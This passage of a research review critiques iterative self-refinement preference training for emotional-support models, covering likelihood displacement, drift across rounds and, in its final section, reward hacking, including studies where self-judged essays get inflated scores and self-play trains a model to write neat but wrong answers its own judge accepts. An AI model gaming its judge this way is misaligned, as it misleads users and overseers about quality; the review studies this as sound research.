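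Razin and colleagues produced displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Roughly speaking, pushing "Never" down also pushed "No" down because both words are negative.

A more practical test had the same outcome. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained it to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training reduced the share of these requests that the model refused from 74.4% to 33.4%.

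They trace the problem to similarity between the two answers inside the model. At each position in an answer, a language model computes a vector, called a hidden embedding, from which it predicts the next token. Let $a$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and $b$ the sum over the rejected one. Their similarity score is

$$\text{CHES} = a \cdot b - \lVert a \rVert^2,$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. When Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of pairs with different scores, the ranking by score matched the severity of displacement exactly. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict it.

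In current models, the vectors of different answers mostly point in similar directions, so the score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer and low when the chosen answer is longer. Refined answers are often longer than the originals, and this length difference should reduce displacement in self-refined pairs, although it also biases DPO. Pairs whose answers share few words can still cause displacement. The man's original and refined answers are worded differently, but both open with sympathy, and Ye and colleagues do not seem to have measured how similar the two answers in such pairs are inside the model.

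The supervised term that Ye and colleagues add for stability also counters displacement. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding such a term prevented the drop in refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusals further. In the support study, the supervised term, if summed over tokens as printed, is strong enough that the chosen answers are unlikely to lose probability. But it also makes the model imitate everything in those answers, including the closing questions and the extra length.

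### Pairs that differ too little

Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, argue that pairs of answers from a single model provide very little training signal. They reason that both answers tend to share the model's style and mistakes, so the model on average assigns them about the same probability, and random variation obscures the preference. This argument is a little loose, because DPO measures both answers against the reference model, so every pair starts with a margin of 0. Still, two nearly identical answers do give a weak signal, because the DPO update subtracts the rejected answer's gradient from the chosen answer's, and whatever the answers have in common tends to cancel.

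Zhao and Li's remedy is to give the model a hint. The model first describes a picture. A stronger outside model, usually GPT-4V, compares the description with a reference answer, identifies things that aren't in the picture, and writes a short hint, such as an instruction to check an object's colour. The first model then writes a new description with the hint in its prompt, and this becomes the chosen answer. Zhao and Li measured an average Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.293 between the chosen and rejected descriptions with hints, compared with 0.172 for ordinary pairs from one model.

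They trained two LLaVA-1.5 models, which take both images and text, on 4,000 examples. Besides the preference loss, they used a term that distils the hinted behaviour into the unhinted model and another that keeps the reference answers probable. AMBER is a benchmark that counts descriptions mentioning absent objects:

| Model | Before training | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
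| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 34.7% | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 31.8% | 15.6% | 11.9% |

Hints helped, but each model got more than 80% of its improvement without them. In Zhao and Li's own results, another method, RLAIF-V, is slightly ahead of theirs on some measures for the 7B model, although they say theirs beats every alternative. The hinted 7B model also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the pictures than the untrained one (49.5% compared with 51.6%), so some of its accuracy may come from saying less.

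In the support study, M0's notes act as a hint that the model writes for itself, so the objection is weaker for M0's first set of pairs than for two answers sampled from the same prompt. The objection becomes more relevant in later rounds, because Ye and colleagues found that chosen and rejected answers grew more alike from one round to the next. They plausibly interpret this as a sign that the model is learning from refinement, but it also weakens the signal and may increase displacement. Zhao and Li's results do not show that self-written hints would be enough. Their hints came from outside models, and their task involved facts that can be checked, such as whether a picture contains a red car. There is no reference answer for what the man with the absent sister needed to hear.

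### Correcting one fault and causing another

In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) tested what happens when preference pairs penalise a single fault. Their test case was motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people change habits such as heavy drinking by working with their mixed feelings. When a client argues against changing, a counsellor can fail in opposite ways, either by dropping the subject to keep the client comfortable (capitulation) or by arguing, warning or giving orders (confrontation).

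Chen and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 3 on two axes. Goal persistence measures whether a reply keeps pursuing the change the client came to discuss. Relational attunement measures whether it respects the client's autonomy and reflects what the client actually said. A good reply is both persistent and attuned, while a capitulating reply is only attuned and a confrontational one is only persistent.

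The study used 452 moments of client resistance from annotated transcripts of demonstration counselling sessions, with 298 for training, 12 for development and 142 for testing. No topic appeared in more than one group. The base models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training sets drew their chosen replies from the same pool and differed in whether the rejected replies gave in to the client or confronted them. The model being trained wrote many of the rejected replies, because scripted bad replies alone had not changed its behaviour.

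Models from three separate families wrote the candidate replies, scored them for training and judged the results. For each test moment, the final judge compared the trained model's reply with the base model's, once on each axis, without knowing which was which. A win rate of 50% means no change, with ties counting as half a win:

| Model and treatment | Goal persistence (95% interval) | Relational attunement (95% interval) |
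|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, instruction in the prompt, no training | 44.7% (36.8–52.9) | 81.0% (73.7–86.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised training on chosen replies | 35.2% (27.8–43.4) | 52.1% (43.9–60.2) |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO against capitulation | 51.8% (43.6–59.8) | 53.2% (45.0–61.2) |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO against both faults | 42.3% (34.4–50.5) | 57.7% (49.5–65.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO against confrontation | 40.0% (35.5–44.7) | 60.7% (56.0–65.2) |
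| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO against confrontation | 38.7% (34.2–43.4) | 51.1% (46.3–55.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO against confrontation | 37.7% (33.2–42.4) | 55.3% (50.5–59.9) |

Penalising confrontation lowered goal persistence in all three models, and attunement rose in only two. In one example, a client says he has five or six beers over a whole evening. The base model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about that. The trained model, although it was not trained to agree with him, says "That's a good point" and adds that how he drinks matters more than the total. Directive phrases such as "you should" also tend to keep the conversation on the drinking, so discouraging them made the models less persistent.

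Penalising capitulation changed little, because training on a pair of answers can correct only a fault the model has, and the base models rarely capitulated. They did so in only 3% to 8.5% of their replies, and were confrontational in 24% to 60%.

The loss of persistence is well supported, since it appeared in all nine training runs. The rise in attunement on Llama is less certain, because no single Llama run showed a clear rise, and the confrontation rows pool three runs on the same 142 moments as if they were 426 separate tests, which makes the intervals too narrow. The persistence scores also have a weakness, because three trained human coders barely agreed with each other on that axis (average agreement 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although their majority agreed with the judge on 76% of the comparisons it decided.

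Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of persistence to preference optimisation, because adding one sentence to the prompt raised attunement to 81.0% without clearly reducing persistence. I think this is only partly justified. The interval for persistence with the added sentence runs from 36.8% to 52.9%, so persistence may have fallen as much as it did under DPO. Supervised training on the chosen replies, with no rejected replies for contrast, also cut persistence to 35.2%. Some of the damage may therefore come from the chosen replies, which is a concern for a method with a strong supervised term.

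In self-refinement, training on a pair of answers meant to correct one fault can also change a model's behavior in other ways that no one was checking. Ye and colleagues set out to correct generic sympathy. The obvious way to make an answer less generic is to add advice or a confident interpretation, and either can override what the person wants. In one of their sample dialogues, a student tells M2 that research is painful and lonely and that they want to drop out. M2 replies that "quitting isn't an option yet" and urges perseverance. The reply is specific and engaged, but Chen and colleagues would also call it confrontation. One dialogue cannot show that training caused this.

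On Qwen3-8B, an even mixture of pairs penalising the two opposite faults gave results between those of the two one-sided sets instead of improving both axes. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.05 made the trade-off worse, with persistence falling to 26.1% and attunement rising to 72.9%. The support study uses a $\beta$ of 0.1, but its other settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

### The missing control

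The support study has no experiment that separates the effect of understanding the user from that of ordinary rewriting. Ye and colleagues compared self-refined, human and GPT-4 answers as the chosen answers, but they did not test self-refinement in which the model makes no attempt to understand the user. One round of training raised the BLEU-2 score of LLaMA without prior fine-tuning from 11.29 to 15.22 with self-refined answers, 14.93 with human answers and 16.37 with GPT-4's answers.

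A suitable test would train three models from M0:

- The first uses the full procedure, with notes on the user's profile, emotion, personality and intention.
- The second uses general refinement. M0 sees the same strategy definitions and has to rate and rewrite its answer to be clearer, warmer and more specific, but the prompt contains nothing about working out who the user is or what they need.
- The third uses shuffled notes. M0 rewrites its answer with notes about a different user in view.

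All three would need the same conversations, the same number of pairs, similar answer lengths and no substitutes written by GPT-4. If the first model beat the second, reading the user would have added something to ordinary rewriting. If it also beat the third, the benefit would depend on the notes being about the right user. If the shuffled notes worked just as well, the result would resemble the one with wrong solutions on Qwen3-8B, and "learning unstated needs" would misdescribe what the model had learned. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) mentions controls with a similar purpose, which separate information about a particular problem from behaviour that extra context brings out in general.

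Matched conversations would test silent inference more directly. Two tenants could send the same final message about having to leave by the 30th, after conversations that differ in only one line. One tenant has asked whether the landlord is allowed to do this, and the other has described twelve years of memories in the flat. A model that infers needs should give legal facts to the first tenant and comfort to the second. A model that has only learned to be specific would mention the landlord's rights or the twelve years but might offer both tenants the same kind of help.

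None of this would require much computing, since Ye and colleagues trained their models on a single graphics card. Collecting human judgements would take more effort, because detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 800 comparisons, or more if many end in ties.

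## How a model changes over repeated rounds

The argument's fifth premise is that repeated rounds add improvements faster than errors. The main threat to this premise is drift, meaning any unintended change over rounds, such as longer answers, less variety or weaker general skills. A habit too slight to notice after one round can be obvious after four if each round strengthens it.

### What one round passes to the next

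When M1 replaces M0, the rejected answers come from M1. M1 also writes the notes and the refined answers, although it was trained only to answer directly. The reference model usually changes too, because developers often freeze a fresh copy at the start of each round. Ye and colleagues do not seem to say which model they use as the reference.

Each round uses the same refinement prompt and takes both sides of the conversation so far from the same datasets, so M1 never continues a conversation shaped by its own earlier replies.

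A refined answer can be at most twice as long as the model's original answer, so the limit rises if the model learns to write longer answers. The limit was 38 words for M0's answer to the man with the absent sister. If M1 learns to write 30-word answers, its refined answers can have 60 words. The filter therefore restricts growth within a round but not across rounds, unless the program compares the refined answer with the dataset's own reply, which has a fixed length.

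### Why a small bias grows

Suppose that the labels follow a fixed hidden score $r$ and that DPO finds the exact optimum. One round then gives

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\propto$ means "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one". If $\pi_1$ becomes the reference for the next round, training multiplies by the same factor again. After $T$ rounds the result is

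$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,T r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training for $T$ rounds at $\beta$ would give the same model as a single round at $\beta/T$. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore restrain the model only as much as one round at 0.033.

Suppose M0 is equally likely to give the man an answer with advice or one without, and that the advice does him no good but the labels favour it by 0.1. This bias is very slight, since under the Bradley-Terry model the answer with advice would win only 52.5% of comparisons. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of advice are $e^1$, or 2.7 to 1, after one round, so 73% of answers include it. After three rounds the odds are $e^3$, or 20 to 1, and the share is 95%. If M0 had remained the reference throughout, the odds would have been 2.7 to 1 after every round.

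Real improvements grow in the same way. If $r$ is the sum of an answer's true quality and a bias, $T$ multiplies both. Repetition makes the model nearly certain to give whichever answer the labels favour, so it helps if quality outweighs the bias and otherwise does harm.

Real training does not fully meet the assumptions behind this result. It stops short of the exact optimum, and in self-refinement the scores change because the refiner changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses rewards that differ from round to round. In the simple formula, $T r$ becomes the sum of the rounds' rewards, so biases that change direction partly cancel and only consistent ones keep growing. Some habits, unlike length and warmth, also have a natural limit. Once M1 ends nearly every answer with a question, refinement has no question left to add, and the pairs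 stop reinforcing the habit.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, found the same growth without DPO or a reference model. In their setting, people choose a favourite from $K$ generated images, and the next model learns to imitate the winners. When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds are equivalent to RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. A smaller $K$ slows the process. With $K = 2$ and a score gap of 1, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring image are 1.6 to 1 after one round and 4.5 to 1 after three, compared with 2.7 to 1 and 20 to 1 when $K$ is very large. This is relevant to the emotional-support study because that study's loss includes a supervised term that imitates the chosen answers with no reference model to restrain it.

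Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where the variance is over the current model's outputs and $r_*$ is the highest score within the starting model's reach. The guaranteed gain depends on how much the outputs vary in quality, and selecting the best ones uses up that variation. The model ends up producing only the outputs that scored highest at the start, in their original proportions. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) reaches a similar limit when individual preferences vary.

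That limit serves unstated needs poorly. If comfort scores highest on average across the three tenants who send the same message, a model trained this way for long enough would comfort all three. Rewriting can do better than pure selection, because M0 may write refined answers that it would almost never give directly. But rewriting still draws on the same model's knowledge, and the labels still cannot distinguish between the tenants.

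### The emotional-support study, round by round

Ye and colleagues trained for two rounds. They report BLEU-2, which measures overlap with human supporters' replies, and Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences in the output that are different from one another:

| Base model | BLEU-2: M0 | M1 | M2 | Distinct-2: M0 | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 18.38 | 20.22 | 20.06 | 90.84 | 90.97 | 91.43 |
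| Qwen | 19.18 | 19.80 | 20.02 | 90.68 | 91.23 | 94.21 |
| Mistral | 19.44 | 20.45 | 20.25 | 91.20 | 90.91 | 92.65 |

On average, BLEU-2 rose by 1.16 points in the first round and fell by 0.05 in the second. Ye and colleagues support their claim of "continuous improvement" mainly by comparing the model before the first round (M0) with the model after the second (M2), which obscures that nearly all of the gain came from the first round. BLEU is a weak measure of emotional support, and the human ratings they report rose in both rounds, so the flat scores don't show that the second round was useless. Their table also has an error: the percentage changes for METEOR are copied from the BLEU-3 column. METEOR rose by 15.8% in LLaMA's first round, not the printed 5.96%.

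Distinct-2 rose overall for all three models, which Ye and colleagues take as evidence of greater diversity. But scores above 90% suggest that they computed it within each answer, since thousands of answers together would repeat many word pairs. In that case, a model could give everyone the same answer and still score close to 100%, as long as that answer repeated few word pairs. The measure would show that individual answers repeat themselves less, but it could not detect the loss of variety across answers that the theory predicts.

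General skills slipped a little. Ye and colleagues tested the LLaMA models on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | M0 | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.92 | 74.83 | 73.54 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 58.03 | 55.52 | 55.52 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 52.72 | 49.25 | 49.57 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 45.40 | 44.40 | 44.20 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 37.24 | 37.68 | 37.55 |
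| Average | 53.46 | 52.34 | 52.08 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its reasoning and instruction-following skills, which fairly summarizes the average. The declines came almost entirely in the first round. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so a 2.5-point drop on it may be due to chance.

If the decline in instruction following is real, though, it matters more here than in an ordinary chatbot, because M1 has to follow a long prompt and return valid JSON to produce the next round's pairs. When it fails, GPT-4's replies are used instead. A model that was getting worse at following instructions would therefore have more of its replies replaced in later rounds, which could hide the decline. Reporting the number of replacements in each round would show whether this happened.

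Ye and colleagues read the growing similarity of chosen and rejected answers as a sign of learning, but the answers would also converge if M1 had started making fewer changes when it refined them. Having M0 refine M1's answers and M1 refine M0's could separate the two explanations. If M0 also changed little in M1's answers, M1's answers before refinement had probably improved.

### Do self-refined pairs keep their value?

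Ye and colleagues tested their claim that self-refined pairs keep improving while fixed answers have less and less to teach. They used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct without the first fine-tuning stage and varied only the source of the chosen answers:

| Source of chosen answers | BLEU-2: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Gain in round 2 | Distinct-2: round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 11.29 | 14.93 | 16.99 | 13.80% | 93.71 | 92.75 |
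| GPT-4 | 11.29 | 16.37 | 17.40 | 6.29% | 93.45 | 84.12 |
| Self-refinement | 11.29 | 15.22 | 16.69 | 9.66% | 95.67 | 82.96 |

The results support the claim when self-refined answers are compared with GPT-4's, but not clearly when they are compared with human ones. On BLEU-2, human answers gained more in the second round than self-refined answers did. On BLEU-3, which also counts three-word sequences, self-refined answers gained more, at 16.39% compared with 13.61% for human answers. They also gained more on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap. But after two rounds, self-refinement had the lowest score of the three on all four measures in Ye and colleagues' table.

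That table also misstates the first-round BLEU-2 gain from human answers as 24.36%. A rise from 11.29 to 14.93 is 32.2%; dividing by the new score instead of the old one gives roughly the printed figure. With the correction, the BLEU-2 gain from self-refined answers shrank faster, from 34.8% to 9.7%, than the gain from human answers, which fell from 32.2% to 13.8%.

The test is somewhat unfair to self-refinement, because the human answers come from ESConv, the same collection as the reference replies used for scoring. It also doesn't test the idea of fixed data very well, because Ye and colleagues split the human and GPT-4 data in half and used a different half in each round, so the second round had new conversations and answers.

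Distinct-2 fell from 95.67 to 82.96, the largest sign of drift in the study. Longer answers may be the cause, since they have more chances to repeat a word pair and the verbose untrained model scored only 72.83. Training on GPT-4's answers caused a similar fall, while training on human answers caused hardly any. In the main experiment, where the models first learned from human supporters, Distinct-2 did not fall in the second round. That first stage might protect against this kind of drift, but each condition seems to have been run only once.

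### Two rounds with and without outside information

Zeng and colleagues also trained for two rounds, and they compared both versions of EVOLVE with several other methods on the same prompts. Iterative DPO samples four separate answers, which EVOLVE's reward model scores. Self-Rewarding works like iterative DPO except that the model scores its own answers. SPIN always treats an answer from an existing dataset as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for direct answers:

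| Method | Llama: before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Mistral: before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVOLVE, reward model | 19.1% | 32.7% | 45.0% | 16.2% | 29.1% | 39.3% |
| EVOLVE, order of writing | 19.1% | 23.9% | 28.4% | 16.2% | 19.7% | 22.2% |
| Iterative DPO | 17.9% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 19.0% | 29.7% | 39.5% |
| Self-Rewarding | 17.9% | 19.3% | 18.2% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 21.9% |
| SPIN | 17.9% | 15.5% | 13.2% | 19.0% | 14.8% | 12.9% |

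The comparison between iterative DPO and Self-Rewarding is the most informative, because the two differ mainly in what scores the answers. In iterative DPO, where a reward model scored them, both base models roughly doubled their win rates. In Self-Rewarding, where the models scored their own answers, Llama's win rate ended almost where it started and Mistral's rose 2.9 points. Yuan and colleagues had earlier found steady gains from self-scoring, but with a 70-billion-parameter model, which is probably a better judge than one of 7 or 8 billion.

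EVOLVE with labels based on order of writing is the closest of these to the emotional-support method, and it improved in both rounds. This is the best evidence here for the fifth premise, but it is somewhat weakened because the model had already learned from other people's labelled pairs how to refine answers, and the second round used 10,000 prompts, up from 5,000 in the first.

SPIN's decline supports what Ye and colleagues say about fixed answers. Once a model writes better answers than those in the dataset, SPIN wrongly labels the dataset's answers as better, and more rounds make the model worse.

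Zeng and colleagues then ran EVOLVE for three more rounds, with labels based on the order in which the answers were written. The refined answers stopped improving, while the direct answers kept getting better and narrowed the gap. The researchers expect it to close almost completely.

As the model's direct answers catch up with its refined ones, further rounds of training increasingly teach it the refiner's bias. Suppose that refining improves answers by 0.4 in the first round, 0.2 in the second and 0 in the third, while always adding a pull of 0.1 towards unneeded advice. The bias is then a fifth of the training signal in the first round, a third in the second and all of it in the third. So even if the fifth premise is true at the start, it eventually becomes false unless the refiner keeps improving. Researchers discuss a related limit as the generation-verification gap, the difference between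 how well a model recognises good answers and how well it produces them. Once that gap closes, the model can't learn any more from its own judgements.

The model may even get worse at refining. Zeng and colleagues had every trained model revise its answers three times. After one round of iterative DPO, revision lowered Mistral's win rate from 29.7% to 15.3%. After two rounds, revision lowered it from 39.5% to 7.3%. The model had become much better at answering but, at least on this benchmark, much worse at refining. Llama did not have this problem, and on Arena-Hard, a set of mostly technical questions, revision lowered the twice-trained Mistral's score by only about 6 points. The emotional-support study also trains models to answer directly and then relies on them to refine, and one of its base models is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Comparing M1's refined answers with its direct ones would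 show whether it also got worse at refining.

Wang and colleagues found less encouraging results with their version of iterative DPO. The model sees the user's complaint only when writing the chosen answer, so each pair resembles a refined answer and its original. In a five-round run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they report that performance peaked in the first round. But in a smaller run with about 4,000 examples, the model's WildBench score rose from 47.1 after one round to 48.9 after two, about where it had started (48.7). With all the complaints, the score went from 46.3 after one round to 46.2 after two. Because the direction of the second-round change depended on the size of the dataset, changes of a point or two are weak evidence, including those in the emotional-support study.

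### Drift when every label is right

Better labels do not prevent all drift. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions with known answers. In each round, a model wrote 50 answers to every problem, and a program checked them against the known answer. The model then trained by imitating the correct answers, by DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or by alternating between the two.

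Accuracy usually rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or dipped. Mistral, for example, went from 61.8% to 72.8% on GSM8K with the alternating method. Wu and colleagues then used the Mistral models to examine what had changed beyond accuracy.

Researchers collected the problems that a later model solved and the first model had failed. They then let the first model try each one up to 64 times, and it solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that training mostly taught the model to pick answers it could already produce, much as the theory of Ferbach and colleagues predicts. The evidence for this is stronger for mathematics than for the common-sense questions, because those are multiple choice and 64 attempts would often include the right option by luck.

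Over the same rounds, a model's 50 answers to a problem became more alike in wording, meaning and the equations they used, whether they were correct or not. Wu and colleagues call rising accuracy alongside a decline in other abilities "self-improvement reversal".

They also trained models on GSM8K and tested them on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. DPO raised overall accuracy but widened the relative accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels. They say the model improved on simple problems at the expense of complex ones, although a relative gap can also widen when accuracy on hard problems rises, but more slowly.

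In mathematics, a narrower range of answers does little harm if the remaining ones are right. A request for emotional support has many good answers, and the best one depends on the person. Losing variety would therefore do more harm there, because the model could stop giving answers that only some users need.

### Ways to limit drift

Keeping M0 as the reference in every round limits the total distance a model can move. A pair that M1 already separates by a margin of 2 then starts the second round with an influence of 0.12. Resetting the reference to M1 returns the margin to 0 and the influence to 0.50. But a fixed reference limits real improvements as well as bias, and it has no effect on the supervised term, which may be the stronger part of the loss in the emotional-support study.

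SynPO restarts from the initial model in every round, which has a similar effect. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, its win rate on Llama was 23.5% after one round and 23.1% after two, so it neither collapsed nor improved.

Using new conversations in each round keeps a model from memorising particular pairs. It also gives the model more to learn, because after a round of training its first answers to the old conversations may already be close to its refined ones. Zeng and colleagues used new prompts in every round, while Ye and colleagues do not seem to say whether they did so in their main experiment. New conversations cannot correct a bias in the refiner, though. If M1 adds advice whenever it refines an answer, it will add advice for new users too.

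Mixing in human data works differently, because it keeps pulling the model back towards a fixed set of answers. Let $p_t$ be the model after $t$ rounds, $\hat{p}_t$ the distribution of the answers selected from it, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the human or reference data, and $\eta$ the share of selected answers in the next training set. Then, if the model learns its training data exactly,

$$p_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}} + \eta\,\hat{p}_t.$$

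In the earlier example, a bias toward one of two equally likely answers led to odds of 20 to 1 after three rounds. If 20% of each training set is reference data in which both answers are equally common, the odds after three rounds are 4.8 to 1, and they never exceed 6 to 1. Ferbach and colleagues prove that under this kind of mixing, the average reward still ends up higher than it started.

ESConv is the obvious source of human data for the emotional-support study, but models trained on it fall back on "It sounds like...", the habit the method is supposed to remove. Mixing ESConv into every round would limit new bad habits but preserve some old ones. Answers that people had chosen specifically for meeting an unstated need would be better but expensive, and much of the method's appeal is that it avoids that expense.

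Some methods try to preserve variety directly. *DIVE* (2025) samples more answers per question as the rounds go on, keeps data from all earlier rounds, and selects training examples for diversity as well as quality. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tracks which features of an answer decide a preference and keeps their mix close to that of the original human data. After four rounds of this method, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.6% to 15.2%. Iterative DPO, whose mix of features had moved away from the original, reached 13.1%.

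Other methods address the shrinking difference between chosen and rejected answers. According to Wang and colleagues, Temporal Self-Rewarding draws the two answers from past and future versions of the model, and CREAM adds a consistency term to make the labels more stable. The emotional-support method could follow DRIFT in keeping the rejected answers fixed, using M0's answers in every round. This would keep the chosen and rejected answers clearly different, but training would continue to correct faults that M1 no longer has.

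The simplest protection is to stop training in time, but the evidence doesn't support any fixed number of rounds. BLEU-2 levelled off after one round in the emotional-support study, DRIFT peaked in the fourth, and accuracy in Wu and colleagues' experiments rose for four or five. A better approach would be to run a blind comparison of 200 refined answers with the originals before each round. Training could stop once people prefer the refined answer less than about 57% of the time, two standard errors above chance. The same check could track average length, the share of answers that end with a question, and how much answers vary between users. If those keep changing after people have stopped preferring the refined answers, the model is drifting and no longer improving.

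## Reward hacking when a model judges its own revisions

Reward hacking occurs when a model scores better on the measure that training optimises but does no better, or does worse, at what the measure stands for. If M0 misreads the man with the absent sister and offers only sympathy, and nothing in training favours that mistake, it is an ordinary error that another attempt might avoid. If later models write longer answers only because their training examples happened to be long, that is drift. If a judge model scores long answers higher, and the model learns to write them although they are no more useful to the man, that is reward hacking. The answers may look the same in the last two cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the training rewarded.

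Let $u(x,y)$ be how much an answer helps the user, $\hat{r}(x,y)$ the score used in training, and $\varepsilon = \hat{r} - u$ the error in that score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how hacking can arise even when the score is accurate on average over the comparisons used to fit it. Training moves the model towards answers with high scores, including answers for which $\varepsilon$ is large and positive.

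An inflated score alone does not show reward hacking. If $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and follow the same bell-shaped distribution, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better, but it is still the right choice. The problem starts when the model runs out of easy ways to raise $u$. Once every answer mentions the recital and the sister, the easiest way to raise the score may be to add another sentence of praise, which the judge scores highly but the man does not need.

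### Where the measure is hidden

Ye and colleagues train no reward model, so M0's own standard for a better answer serves as $\hat{r}$. People wrote part of that standard into the refinement prompt, and M0 supplies the rest when it identifies weaknesses and fixes them. The method always labels the refined answer as better, so the labels reflect M0's standard.

This makes reward hacking hard to notice. A developer who uses a reward model can at least compare its rising scores with people's opinions. Here every refined answer passes in every round, so the developer has no rising score to check.

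However, this method is less likely to exploit the judge's mistakes than one that generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which is in effect a search for those mistakes. M0 normally writes one rewrite, and training copies whatever habits appear in it. The trained model is therefore more likely to pick up M0's misconceptions about good support than to find new ways to get undeserved high scores. That would change if the program asked for new rewrites until M0 gave one full marks.

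### A model that grades its own edits

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that refinement can lead to reward hacking without any training. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both judge and author. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author used this feedback to rewrite it. The roles took turns for five steps, so each run produced five new versions.

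Both roles used a rubric that covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and included an overall score. Pan and colleagues gave the same rubric to 23 human annotators, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three annotators scored each version, and nobody scored two versions from the same run. Since people and models had the same criteria, different instructions can't explain a gap between their scores.

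With GPT-3.5, the judge's overall scores rose and stayed high, while human scores fell for the last version. Human scores for the essays kept rising only on conventions. On the other criteria, they levelled off after one revision or fell in the later ones. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and human scores rose towards the end.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, given each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback, produced scores close to the human ones, so the inflation did not come simply from using a model as a judge. Pan and colleagues also varied whether each role was given one or three previous steps. When both GPT-3.5 roles were given the same number, the judge's scores moved away from the human ones, and more so with three steps than with one. When the roles were given different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each setting,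 it may not have disappeared.

In the emotional-support study, M0 writes its notes, score, feedback and rewrite in a single reply, so the same model writes and judges with the same context. However, M0 revises each answer only once, and the essay experiment suggests that the first revision is most likely to help. In later rounds, retrained models again revise each answer once, a setup that Pan and colleagues did not test.

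### Training that makes errors more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a model also trains on its own verdicts. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and the GSM8K mathematics problems. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged whether they were correct, without seeing the solutions. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones, trained the model on the pairs with DPO, and repeated the process. This kind of training is called self-play. Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning for answering, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of wrong answers to study.

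On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while the share that were correct went from 0.209 to 0.202. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average and were neatly set out, but contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the judge's verdicts did not inflate, which shows that the problem came from the reward rather than from DPO.

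Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and $g$ the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - a\,g \;\le\; 1-a.$$

Since $f$ cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. In the main experiment the gap reached 0.735, close to its ceiling of 0.791. When the model could reason step by step and started with an accuracy of 0.836, the gap was only 0.086. Judges are therefore easiest to exploit on tasks where the model is often wrong, and inferring unstated needs can be such a task. When a tenant sends only the landlord message, the best guess is right half the time, so the ceiling is 0.5.

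The emotional-support study's labelling rule is equivalent to a judge that accepts every rewrite. Its false-positive rate is 1 before any training, and the gap between the share of rewrites it accepts and the share that are actually better is the share that are no better than the originals.

Zhou found a much better way of judging the mathematics answers. When the judge was told to recompute the answer and reject anything it was unsure of, it still accepted 0.719 of the wrong answers after self-play. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, although the judge was the same model and could still see the answer it was judging. (This test used 128 problems, so 0.012 probably represents a single mistake.)

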